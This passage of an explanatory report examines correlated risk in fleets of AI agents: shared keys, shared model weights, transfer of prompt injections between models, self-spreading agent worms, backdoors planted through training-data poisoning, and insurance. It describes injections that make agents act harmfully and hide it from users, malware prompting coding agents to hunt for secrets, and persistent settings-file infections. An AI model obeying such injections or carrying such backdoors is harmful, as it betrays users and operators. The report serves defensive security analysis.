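The Taiwanese e-commerce company 91APP also found traces of ARTEX after a break-in on 3 October. The attacker entered through an outdated internal tool, found a database key in the company's code-management system and copied orders. That one key exposed customers of several shops that used 91APP, including a coffee chain and a snack maker, and fraudsters then sent some of these customers convincing messages about their orders. 91APP first contacted the shops 11 days after the first customer complaint. As 李 points out, anyone can download ARTEX,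 so its traces do not show that the same people carried out these attacks.

The evidence that the agents were important comes largely from the breached companies, and a company looks less careless if a swarm of AI agents broke into it. Many of the weaknesses were old and simple. An ordinary script could have found the unencrypted keys in Zeabur's repository, and the attacker who used LiteLLM's master key could have taken it from a public file. The attacker who breached Zeabur in August needed little more than three hours to reach the company's highest-level cloud key, and Lin, in a detailed account of that breach, does not attribute the attacker's speed to AI.

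Still, even if agents only save attackers time, they shorten the time defenders have to respond. Railway noticed its intruder after six and a half hours, more than twice as long as the quickest ARTEX attacks took to gain high-level access. If a company relies on a person to read an alert and investigate, the attacker may already have the keys by then.

### Did attackers take control of the agents?

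Attackers have used other people's AI agents on a large scale at least once. In August 2025, they stole a token for publishing Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, and released versions that contained malware. The malware looked for AI coding agents on developers' computers, such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini tool, and prompted each one it found with the same instruction to search for files that might contain secrets.

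The Nx attack is only a partial example of the fleet-wide takeover that shared secrets could allow. The agents shared no secret, and the attacker reached them through infected software. The malware was already running on the computers and could have searched them without an agent's help. A closer match would be an attacker who stole one key and used it to direct all 1,000 of the retailer's customer-service agents to send refunds to the wrong accounts.

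At LiteLLM, an attacker came close to that kind of control. The stolen master key belonged to a platform that runs agents, but the attacker is known to have used it to get the GitHub token, which was more valuable. The malicious release then let the attacker run commands on infected gateways. Obsidian Security had shown that a hijacked gateway can send instructions to the agents behind it, so the attacker may have been able to direct other companies' agents too. The malware's known purpose was to steal credentials and keep access to the machines.

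In the other incidents, the known losses are bills, copied data and one alleged theft of cryptocurrency. These incidents show that a single credential can expose the secrets of hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of customers, but they are much weaker evidence of how often attackers could, or do, take over the agents.

One reason is that thieves have had an easier way to profit. They can sell an AI key within hours, whereas directing a company's agents requires learning what those agents do and how to make money from it. A thief who steals a tool token can also use the agent's access without controlling the agent, as the Drift attackers did. Directing agents could become more attractive to thieves as companies let agents make larger payments or change more important systems.

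The other reason is that misuse of agents would be harder to detect. LLMjacking leaves the victim with a bill, and stolen data sometimes turns up in fraud or extortion. If an attacker gave a few false instructions to agents that all use one account, the log would show that account doing its usual work. To find the misuse, the owner would have to compare the agents' actions with what customers had asked for, and many companies may not keep the records to do that.

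## Do shared model weights make agents fail together?

Agents that run on the same model tend to fall for the same attacks, although an attack that fools one copy does not always fool the others. A flaw in a base model can also pass to the products that companies build on it. Unlike someone who steals a shared key, an attacker who exploits a shared model still has to mislead each agent, and can then do only what that agent's access allows.

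A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Copies with identical weights calculate the same probabilities from the same text, and the software then usually uses those probabilities to pick a word at random. Suppose a hidden instruction in a complaint has a 60% chance of making one of the retailer's agents pay a false refund. It has the same chance with each of the other 999 agents if they have the same standing instructions and tools and read the same complaint. An attacker who sends the complaint to all 1,000 can expect about 600 refunds.

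Fixing a weakness in a model takes longer than cancelling a leaked key, which an owner can often do within seconds. The developer has to train the model further, test it and release a new version, which may still have the weakness.

If the model runs on the provider's servers, however, the provider can replace it for all customers at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model that had failed in ways earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access after making changes. Only some staff were using that model, and withdrawing a popular one would disrupt far more people. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), written from an insurer's point of view, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% and warns that an abrupt withdrawal could change the risks of many businesses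 at once. With open weights, which anyone can download, every operator has to replace its own copy, and some probably never will.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attack built on one model can work on another whose weights the attacker has never seen. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed this with jailbreaks, which make a chatbot answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Their program added a string of characters to a request and improved the string step by step, using the weights of small open models to estimate which changes would make those models more likely to agree.

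The resulting strings worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in up to 84% of cases and on Google's PaLM-2 in 66%, but on Claude in only 2.1%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. The models attacked were chatbots without tools, and their makers have long since replaced them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement on agents, taken from a public competition. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and then hide it from the user in its final reply.

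Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts per success, so fooling 1,000 agents with unrelated weaknesses would take about 200,000 attempts. If the agents share a model, the attacker can search for a working attack once and reuse it.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in their study to see how well attacks can be reused. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models they had first beaten. This rate doesn't determine how many agents in a fleet a single attack would fool. If every attack works half the time, each one fools about half the fleet. But if half the attacks always work and the others succeeded only by luck, an attack may fool nearly every agent or almost none.

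The results on other models depended heavily on which model the attack had first beaten.

| Model first beaten | Success when rerun on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

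Attacks that beat a strong model usually work on weaker ones, but the reverse is rare. The first row is based on only 44 attacks. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may have inflated the transfer rates. They also saw the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers can rarely see.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. On average, other models were also hijacked in 82.5% of the tasks in which an injection hijacked GPT-5. *QueryIPI* (2025) reports a much lower figure for coding agents, an average success rate of 26% across three models. One of its attacks relied on how the coding tool Copilot arranged its tool descriptions, and failed when the researchers changed Copilot's underlying model.

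Attackers can generate new injections instead of reusing a fixed text. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained language models to write injections, first against an easy target, GPT-5-nano, and then against versions of GPT-5.6. The attack models trained only on GitHub tasks, but they also succeeded on shopping and everyday tasks, against target models they had not trained on, and in a separate test with 629 injection cases. A company that switches models may stop one injection and then face a new one from the same attack model.

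### Why different models share mistakes

Models from different companies also make many of the same ordinary mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on correct answers anyway.

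In the first set, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%. In the second set, which mostly had ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. These baselines are probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would often pick the same ones.

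The comparisons between pairs do not have this problem. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer who chooses two suppliers for safety may therefore get two very similar models.

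Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used a mathematical model of hiring to show that the average quality of decisions can fall when all employers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement and never suddenly fails. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, every employer does too, whereas employers judging separately would make different mistakes and one of them might hire the candidate.

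Kim and colleagues tested a related concern by using real CVs to simulate 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be due to error.

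Monoculture does not always lead to worse decisions. In simulations described in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a single system that combined several algorithms made the best choices, separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary monoculture came last. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one model of a hiring market.

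These hiring studies are only a partial guide to security because they cover mistakes that no attacker caused. An attacker looks for the rare input on which a model fails and can then reuse it, so a model that is right 99% of the time may still be easy to exploit.

### What stolen weights add

An attacker who wants to test injections on a closed model must send them to the provider's service. Each attempt costs money and leaves a record, and the provider can block the account. A thief with a copy of the weights can test as many injections as their computers can run, without the provider seeing them. The thief can also use methods that calculate from the weights how to improve an attack, such as Zou and colleagues' search.

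Stolen weights would let an attacker practise on the target model itself. Attackers can already practise on open models, but the competition results suggest that this is a poor substitute when the target is well defended. None of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

An attacker with a copy of a base model may be able to jailbreak the models built from it. Many companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own purpose. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks worked significantly better on a fine-tuned model when they were developed on its own base model rather than an unrelated one. The experiments used publicly released base models, but someone who stole a private one would have the same advantage against every model that customers had built from it.

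Attackers do not need to steal a model's weights to find attacks, since people found dozens that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 through an ordinary web page. A stolen copy also does not reveal everything that protects a live agent. The provider may run separate filters on its servers, and the agent's operator sets its own limits on tools, so an attack that works on the copy can still fail against the live agent. But the provider cannot get the copy back. It can only move customers to a new model, and if that model is a fine-tuned version of the old one, the thief can still practice on the stolen copy.

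### Messages that spread from agent to agent

Agents increasingly read one another's output, so an injection can reach agents the attacker never contacted. In Morris II, a 2024 experiment, researchers planted text in an email that made AI email assistants copy the text into the messages they sent. According to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the assistants were simplified versions in a test environment, and the attack gained no lasting control over them.

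*Agent Smith* (2024) simulated spread on a much larger scale, with agents that chatted in pairs and stored images in a shared format. The researchers gave a specially altered image to 1,024 of about a million agents, and it affected almost all of them before the 32nd round of chats. Growing from 1,024 to a million takes about ten doublings. In a smaller simulation with 256 agents, ordinary text injections infected none.

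Zhang and colleagues later tested unmodified copies of the personal agent OpenClaw on a closed network. Their attack first got an agent to write the attacker's text into its own settings file. The agent then loaded the text every time it started, followed its instructions and passed it on to other agents. The researchers counted a trial as successful only if every step worked.

The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% for agents running on the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for those on Minimax-M2.5. Across all five models, it succeeded most often, at 82%, when an infected agent recommended a malicious skill to others. In separate tests of up to five steps, chains that used skills lasted 4.8 steps on average, compared with 3.0 for chains that relied on agents repeating the text in their own words, because the wording became weaker and vaguer each time.

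How fast such an attack spreads at first depends on two numbers. If each infected agent reaches k new agents per round and the attack succeeds with probability s, the average number of new infections that it causes per round is

R = k × s

The outbreak grows as long as infected agents pass the attack on faster than operators clean them up. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent reaches five new agents per round (k = 5), which gives R = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. They projected that if operators cleaned up 5% of infections each round, the attack could still take over about 95% of 40,000 agents running Kimi-K2.5, the more resistant model. But they did not measure k in real use. At the same clean-up rate, a Kimi-K2.5 outbreak would die out if each infected agent reached fewer than about one new agent every eight rounds, and many personal agents may rarely talk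 to other agents.

A mix of models would have slowed this attack without stopping it. If a network had equal numbers of agents on each of the five models, the average success rate would be 63%, and R would still be 3.15 at k = 5. Replacing an infected agent's model would not remove the infection either, because the text is in the agent's settings file. The text was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials where the researchers checked. OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public deployments the researchers examined had the controls needed to break the cycle switched on.

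Attacks can also spread between different kinds of agent software. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, passed an attack through three steps across different agent frameworks without adapting it to each. They withheld the frameworks' names and described the success rates only as "high" or "lower", so their results are hard to compare with Zhang and colleagues'.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, running on several versions of OpenAI's models, had been active for weeks. One message asked an agent to disclose private data and forward the request. It reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes, causing over 100 model calls at the victims' expense, until the agents reached their action limits. Six agents are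 too few to predict how far the message would have spread across the whole platform, where a small share of agents had developed cautious habits that limited other attacks.

OpenAI has found the same weakness in its own models. In June 2026, while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6, its automated attacker, GPT-Red, produced prompt injections that made agents copy the injected text into outgoing emails and files, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). In two of the three examples, the attacking and attacked models were both based on GPT-5.4-mini. The attacks all took place in simulations, and OpenAI now trains new models to resist such attacks, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026).

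Agents already exchange instructions outside laboratories. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that 18.4% of 39,026 posts on Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, contained wording that could prompt another agent to act. The researchers identified these posts from a list of words and links, so many were probably harmless. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a report of 506 prompt injection attacks on the site. Neither count shows how many agents obeyed. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that agents that researchers linked to OpenAI left about 18,000 posts on the public internet, mostly on one little-used wiki, to share answers to their tasks.

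Moltbook also gives its agents a common weakness unrelated to their models. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that agents that join the site fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. Whoever controls that file could try to direct all the site's agents at once, much as Aisuru's operators infected routers through Totolink's update server.

### Flaws hidden in a base model

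An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model before anyone builds an agent with it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Like a hardcoded password, the trigger works on every copy of the model for anyone who knows it, and users cannot change it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much training data an attacker would have to control to poison a model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, teaching the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

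The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 documents were still enough, at only 0.00016% of the training text. Someone who can publish a few hundred web pages might therefore influence a model that many companies use, if the developer collects those pages and does not filter them out.

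Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why some backdoors survive fine-tuning. Let L measure how badly the model performs the hidden behaviour, so that a low L means a strong backdoor. After one small step of ordinary training,

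L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (g₁ · g₂)

Here η is the size of the step, g₁ is the direction in which the error on the ordinary task rises fastest, and g₂ is the corresponding direction for the backdoor behaviour. If the two directions are similar, their product is positive and ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. If they are opposed, training weakens it. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor barely changes, so fine-tuning on an ordinary task is not guaranteed to remove it.

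Experimental results vary widely. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its standing instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a clean model, so an ordinary quality test would not have exposed the backdoor.

Backdoors designed to last survived fine-tuning better. Those in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) still worked 99–100% of the time after fine-tuning on other tasks. In one test on a small model, updating all the weights without repeating any earlier training data cut the rate to 67%, but also reduced the model's accuracy on its original task to 81%. In image models, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) hides a backdoor that becomes active only after fine-tuning, so a company could test the base model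 carefully and find nothing.

These laboratory results show that a hidden flaw can pass from a base model to the products built on it, but not how often this happens or whether attackers could use the same method to plant more complex behaviour, such as redirecting refunds.

### When one shared model is safer

Two agents with identical weights may still react differently to the same attack. In the competition, the most effective attack strategies against coding agents were mostly different from those against agents using office tools or a computer screen. An agent without a refund tool cannot issue refunds, even if an attacker misleads it. Checks on individual actions also help. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, Kimi-K2.5 let the attacker's text into its settings 65% of the time, but the harmful command ran only 48% of the time because the model often refused it at the next start.

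Such differences protect agents at different companies better than agents at the same company. The retailer's 1,000 agents probably all started from one template and so have the same instructions, tools, permissions and filters. An attack that works on one of them is likely to work on the others. Another shop that uses the same model with a different set-up may well be safe from that attack.

Using several models can also make a fleet more vulnerable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL. If the retailer ran all 1,000 agents on Claude Opus 4.5, an attack picked at random from the collection would work on 25 of them on average. Dividing the agents equally among the three models would raise that average to about 240. The collection contains many attacks that first beat weak models, so the comparison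 favors the strongest one. But the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, so the weaker models would have given little protection even against those attacks.

Using different models helps more if two of them must approve an action. Based on the competition figures, a second model would have resisted between 19% and 56% of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the model, which is far less protection than two independent checks would give. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows mathematically that using different models and separating groups of agents can keep an attack from spreading through a fleet. It also shows that agents on entirely different models can still fail together if they react to the same events. For example, many agents may sell when market prices fall,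 which pushes prices down further. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated financial markets, where shared errors can build up over time.

A large provider can also build defences that few customers could. OpenAI trains its production models against GPT-Red's attacks and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails six times less often on its hardest test of direct injections, in which the attacker addresses the model itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar search for weaknesses in its web browser's agent, so that the company can fix them before criminals use them. OpenAI is reporting on its own products, but the competition, which several rival companies supported, also found that models differed widely in resistance.

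However, a model that many companies choose for its defences will attract more attacks. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas even against Claude Opus 4.5, which faced about 12,000 attempts in three weeks. A model behind millions of agents could face far more, and its provider would have to find and fix each weakness before attackers could exploit it widely.

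## How much does sharing add to the risk?

If a company gives 1,000 agents one key instead of 1,000 separate keys, the expected number of agents compromised each year rises several hundredfold. Moving separate keys into one store may leave that average unchanged, but it replaces frequent small losses with a rare compromise of the whole fleet. Both results follow from simple arithmetic on probabilities that nobody has measured.

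### One key in 1,000 places

Suppose each of the retailer's 1,000 agents keeps its key in one place, such as a settings file, and each place independently has a probability q = 0.001 of leaking the key in a year. The value of q is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. An agent counts as compromised here if a thief can use its access, even if the thief doesn't control the agent itself.

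With separate keys, each leak compromises one agent, so the expected number is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a year.

If all the agents use copies of one key, a leak from any of them compromises all 1,000. The key stays secret only if every place keeps it secret, so the chance of a leak is

1 − (1 − q)^1000 = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.632

The expected number of compromised agents is then 1,000 × 0.632 = 632.

The chance of a leak in a given year is about 63% whether the keys are separate or copied, because the retailer has 1,000 places to protect either way. In a year with a leak, an average of one or two agents are compromised if each has its own key, but all of them are if they share a copied key.

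The retailer could also divide the agents into groups of n, with one key per group. The expected number of compromised agents is then

1,000 × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

| Agents per key (n) | Chance that a given key leaks in a year | Expected number of compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 632 |

In small groups, the expected number of compromised agents grows almost in proportion to n, the number of agents sharing a key. The growth slows in large groups because a second leak of the same key compromises no additional agents. Sharing a key therefore increases the number of agents compromised in an average year as well as in the worst year.

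This holds for a wide range of q. If q were ten times smaller, the expected numbers would be 0.1 with separate keys and 95 with one copied key. If it were ten times larger, they would be 10 and almost 1,000. In both cases, the expected number is roughly 100 times higher or more with the copied key.

The assumption that leaks are independent matters more. Suppose the only danger were a flaw in the agent software that, in one year out of 1,000, made every agent print its key to a public log. All 1,000 agents would be compromised that year under either design, so the expected number of compromised agents per year would be 1 for both.

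Real fleets probably face both kinds of risk. If a common flaw accounts for half of q and separate accidents for the other half, a copied key has a 39% chance of leaking, and the expected number of compromised agents is 394, compared with 1 for separate keys. Separate keys still help a great deal, but they no longer rule out losing the whole fleet, which has a 0.05% chance of happening each year.

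The assumption that each agent's key is stored in only one place is also optimistic. On the machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, each working secret appeared in about eight places. If each of those places leaked independently with probability q, then with separate keys the retailer could expect to lose about 8 agents a year, and the copied key would be almost certain to leak. Copies on one machine often leak together, so the real increase would be smaller.

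### 1,000 keys in one store

Suppose the retailer instead keeps 1,000 separate keys in one store, which uses them for the agents so that the agents hold no copies. Let v be the probability that the store leaks in a year, and assume that a leak exposes every key. The expected number of compromised agents is then 1,000v. If v equals q, the expected number is 1, the same as when each agent holds its own key. It would be as high as with the copied key only if the store had a 63% chance of leaking each year.

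Sharing changes how much the number of compromised agents varies from year to year. Let N be the number of agents and p the probability that a given agent is compromised. Count each agent as 1 if a thief compromises it and 0 otherwise. The variance of one agent's count, which is its average squared distance from its mean, is p(1 − p).

The variance of the total is the sum of these N variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of agents. The covariance of a pair is ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between the two agents. It is 0 if one agent's fate reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fall together. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so if ρ is the same for all of them,

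Var = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p)

= Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With separate, independent keys, ρ is 0 and the variance is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 1. With the shared store, ρ is 1, so the bracket equals 1,000 and the variance is about 999. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, rises from about 1 agent to about 32.

With separate keys, the retailer would lose more than five agents in about one year out of 1,700, while with the store it would lose every agent in one year out of 1,000 and none in the rest. Even a weak correlation has a large effect in a big fleet. At ρ = 0.01, the variance in the number of agents lost is 11 times what it would be with independent keys.

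A rare compromise of the whole fleet can do more harm than many small compromises, even if the average number of compromised agents is the same. One reason is that agents compromised together may have to wait for repair. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated failures, diversification and information security risk*, used a queueing model to study the downtime when many computers with the same software fail together.

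Suppose the retailer has one engineer replacing keys one at a time, each key takes ten minutes, and an agent cannot work until it has a new one. An agent that loses its key alone is back in ten minutes, but if all 1,000 keys leak at once, the average agent waits about 83 hours. Automatic replacement would shorten the wait if the retailer had built and tested it beforehand.

Some stores give agents their keys instead of using the keys on the agents' behalf, so each key can leak from either the agent or the store. With v = q, the expected number of compromised agents is about 2, so such a store raises the average risk unless it also makes the agents less likely to leak their keys.

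Setting v equal to q is convenient but arbitrary. Attackers choose their targets, and a store with 1,000 keys justifies far more effort than one settings file. But a company can afford to have specialists guard one store, though not 1,000 files. Either effect could be larger.

### How long a stolen key works

The damage from a leak also depends on time. Let L be the time until a stolen token expires, and D the time the owner takes to detect the theft and cancel the token. The thief can use it for

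T = min(L, D)

Suppose a thief can extract $10 an hour in false refunds through each compromised agent's access, and the retailer takes 24 hours to detect and cancel a stolen key. Zeabur took about that long to learn of its August breach. If the key never expires, T is 24 hours and the retailer loses $240 per compromised agent. If tokens last one hour, T is at most one hour and the loss is at most $10 per agent. The average yearly loss is the loss per agent multiplied by the expected number of compromised agents.

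| Arrangement | Key that never expires | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | $240 | $10 |
| One store, v = 0.001 | $240 | $10 |
| One copied key | About $152,000 | About $6,300 |

Separate keys cut the loss by a factor of 632 here, compared with 24 for a short life, so the copied one-hour token still costs much more on average than separate keys that never expire. The $10 figure is for a store that holds only one-hour tokens, but many stores also hold refresh tokens, which work for longer.

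A stolen credential works until it expires or the retailer cancels it, whichever comes first. If the retailer uses one-hour tokens, detecting a theft in 12 hours instead of 24 does not reduce the harm. If it can cancel a key within ten minutes of a theft, changing from one-day to one-hour tokens makes little difference.

A token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left. Read and McCarthy saw thieves test stolen keys within 30 minutes. Many one-hour tokens would still work when tested that soon, but none would have lasted the four days before heavy use of one key began.

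The calculation has limits. An intruder who is still inside the system can take each new token as it arrives, so time should be counted from the last theft. Loss also does not always grow steadily with time, since a thief may be able to copy a whole customer database in the first few minutes.

Keeping a key for years adds to the risk too. Under the original assumptions, the retailer's copied key would have a 98% chance of leaking if it stayed in use for four years.

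### Does variety help?

Security researchers had a similar argument about software two decades ago. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, in which nearly all computers had the same weaknesses. It cited a 94% share for Windows in US sales of consumer client software in 2002. The computer industry association that published the paper had already warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, but said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

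Geer and his co-authors distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects against a random fault, because the two machines are unlikely to break at the same moment, but not against a worm that can infect both. They therefore proposed that no operating system run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer wrote that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" in this sense, in 1997.

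A simple example shows what the cap could achieve. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance each year of an attack that disables every computer running it. If all computers run one system, the chance of losing them all in a year is 10%. If they are split evenly between two systems that fail independently, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half of them rises from 10% to 19%. The average loss stays the same, and its variance halves.

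Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 paper, later criticised its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm, for example, infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. He also argued that variety costs money and requires expertise, and that experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two. He thought two systems were little better than one, because potatoes get their protection from hundreds of varieties.

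These objections are much weaker against separate keys. A copied bearer token usually works no matter how the machine it came from is set up. A program can generate 1,000 equally strong random keys as easily as two, and nobody has to learn a new system to use them. The remaining difficulty is delivering and cancelling the keys, and many teams have no system for either.

Schneier's objections apply to running a fleet on several models, because the weaker models can raise the average number of agents that an attack fools.

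A company can also standardise some things and vary others. Birman's *Security Risks from a Software Monoculture* reports the conclusions of a workshop that grouped attacks by what they exploit. The participants thought a monoculture was an effective defence against attacks on badly configured systems, presumably because experts can set up one configuration well and copy it everywhere. Artificial diversity, in which a tool automatically varies each copy of a program, could stop some attacks on software flaws. Attacks that abuse trust would need other defences.

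A thief can use a stolen key because the server trusts whoever holds it. The retailer could therefore give each agent its own key and still start all 1,000 from one carefully checked template, which would prevent mistakes such as a gateway without a master key.

Chen, Kataria and Krishnan used a model to compare software diversity with spending on security and on repairs. They found that diversity is worthwhile only under certain conditions. A company that considers only the convenience of compatible programs will make its software too uniform.

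### Insuring losses that arrive together

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and relies on only some of them having a loss in the same year. In *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019) show how correlation between losses makes this less reliable. In their example, an insurer has 200 customers, each with a 20% chance of losing $1 million in a year, so it can expect to pay $40 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is only about $5.7 million, and a total payout of $100 million is practically impossible.

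Böhme and colleagues then let a common event, such as the discovery of a flaw in standard software, determine 30% of the loss probability. The expected bill is still $40 million, but a bill of $100 million becomes a real possibility. The insurer has to charge more to prepare for such a year, and if the premium rises too far, customers stop buying.

Which customers are compromised together also matters. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) separates the correlation of failures within one company from their correlation across companies. A dishonest employee can damage many of an employer's systems at once but rarely affects other firms, whereas a worm can damage many systems in one company and also spread to others. Correlation within a company influences whether it wants insurance, while insurers set their prices partly by the correlation across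 companies.

The retailer's copied key is like the dishonest employee because a leak compromises all the retailer's agents but no other shop's. An insurer can therefore pool the risk across many shops. Pooling is harder when one supplier stores a separate key for each of 1,000 shops. If the supplier's store leaks, each shop loses only one key, but all 1,000 may make a claim in the same week. This can make the arrangement hard to insure even though it looks safe to each shop.

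Insurers have faced this problem before. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, stopped covering cyber risk in the early 2000s because they feared a "cyber hurricane", according to Böhme and colleagues.

Insurers have been more divided in their response to AI in 2025 and 2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some companies sell cover specifically for AI. AIUC, which launched publicly in July 2025, offers up to $50 million for failures of AI agents, and Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.

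Other insurers are withdrawing AI coverage. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, has offered them an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies since 1 January 2026. W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion that also applies to directors' liability and professional liability. Leung and colleagues relied largely on public descriptions of these products, so their comparison does not show what an insurer would pay on a particular claim.

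None of the products covered the combined losses if one widely used model failed and many policyholders claimed at once. Leung and colleagues consider this the only truly new insurance problem among the threats they examined. Customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover the worst case.

Reinsurance specialists have voiced the same worry. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, finds such losses hard to estimate with existing methods. Swiss Re's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) points to growing reliance on a few cloud and AI providers. According to Asia Insurance Review, a report by Lockton Re and Armilla warns of correlation across portfolios that look diverse. These companies sell or arrange insurance and may benefit from concern about AI, but the arithmetic supports their point.

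Changing providers may not solve the problem. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that AI losses can spread even between customers of different providers. This fits the finding that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

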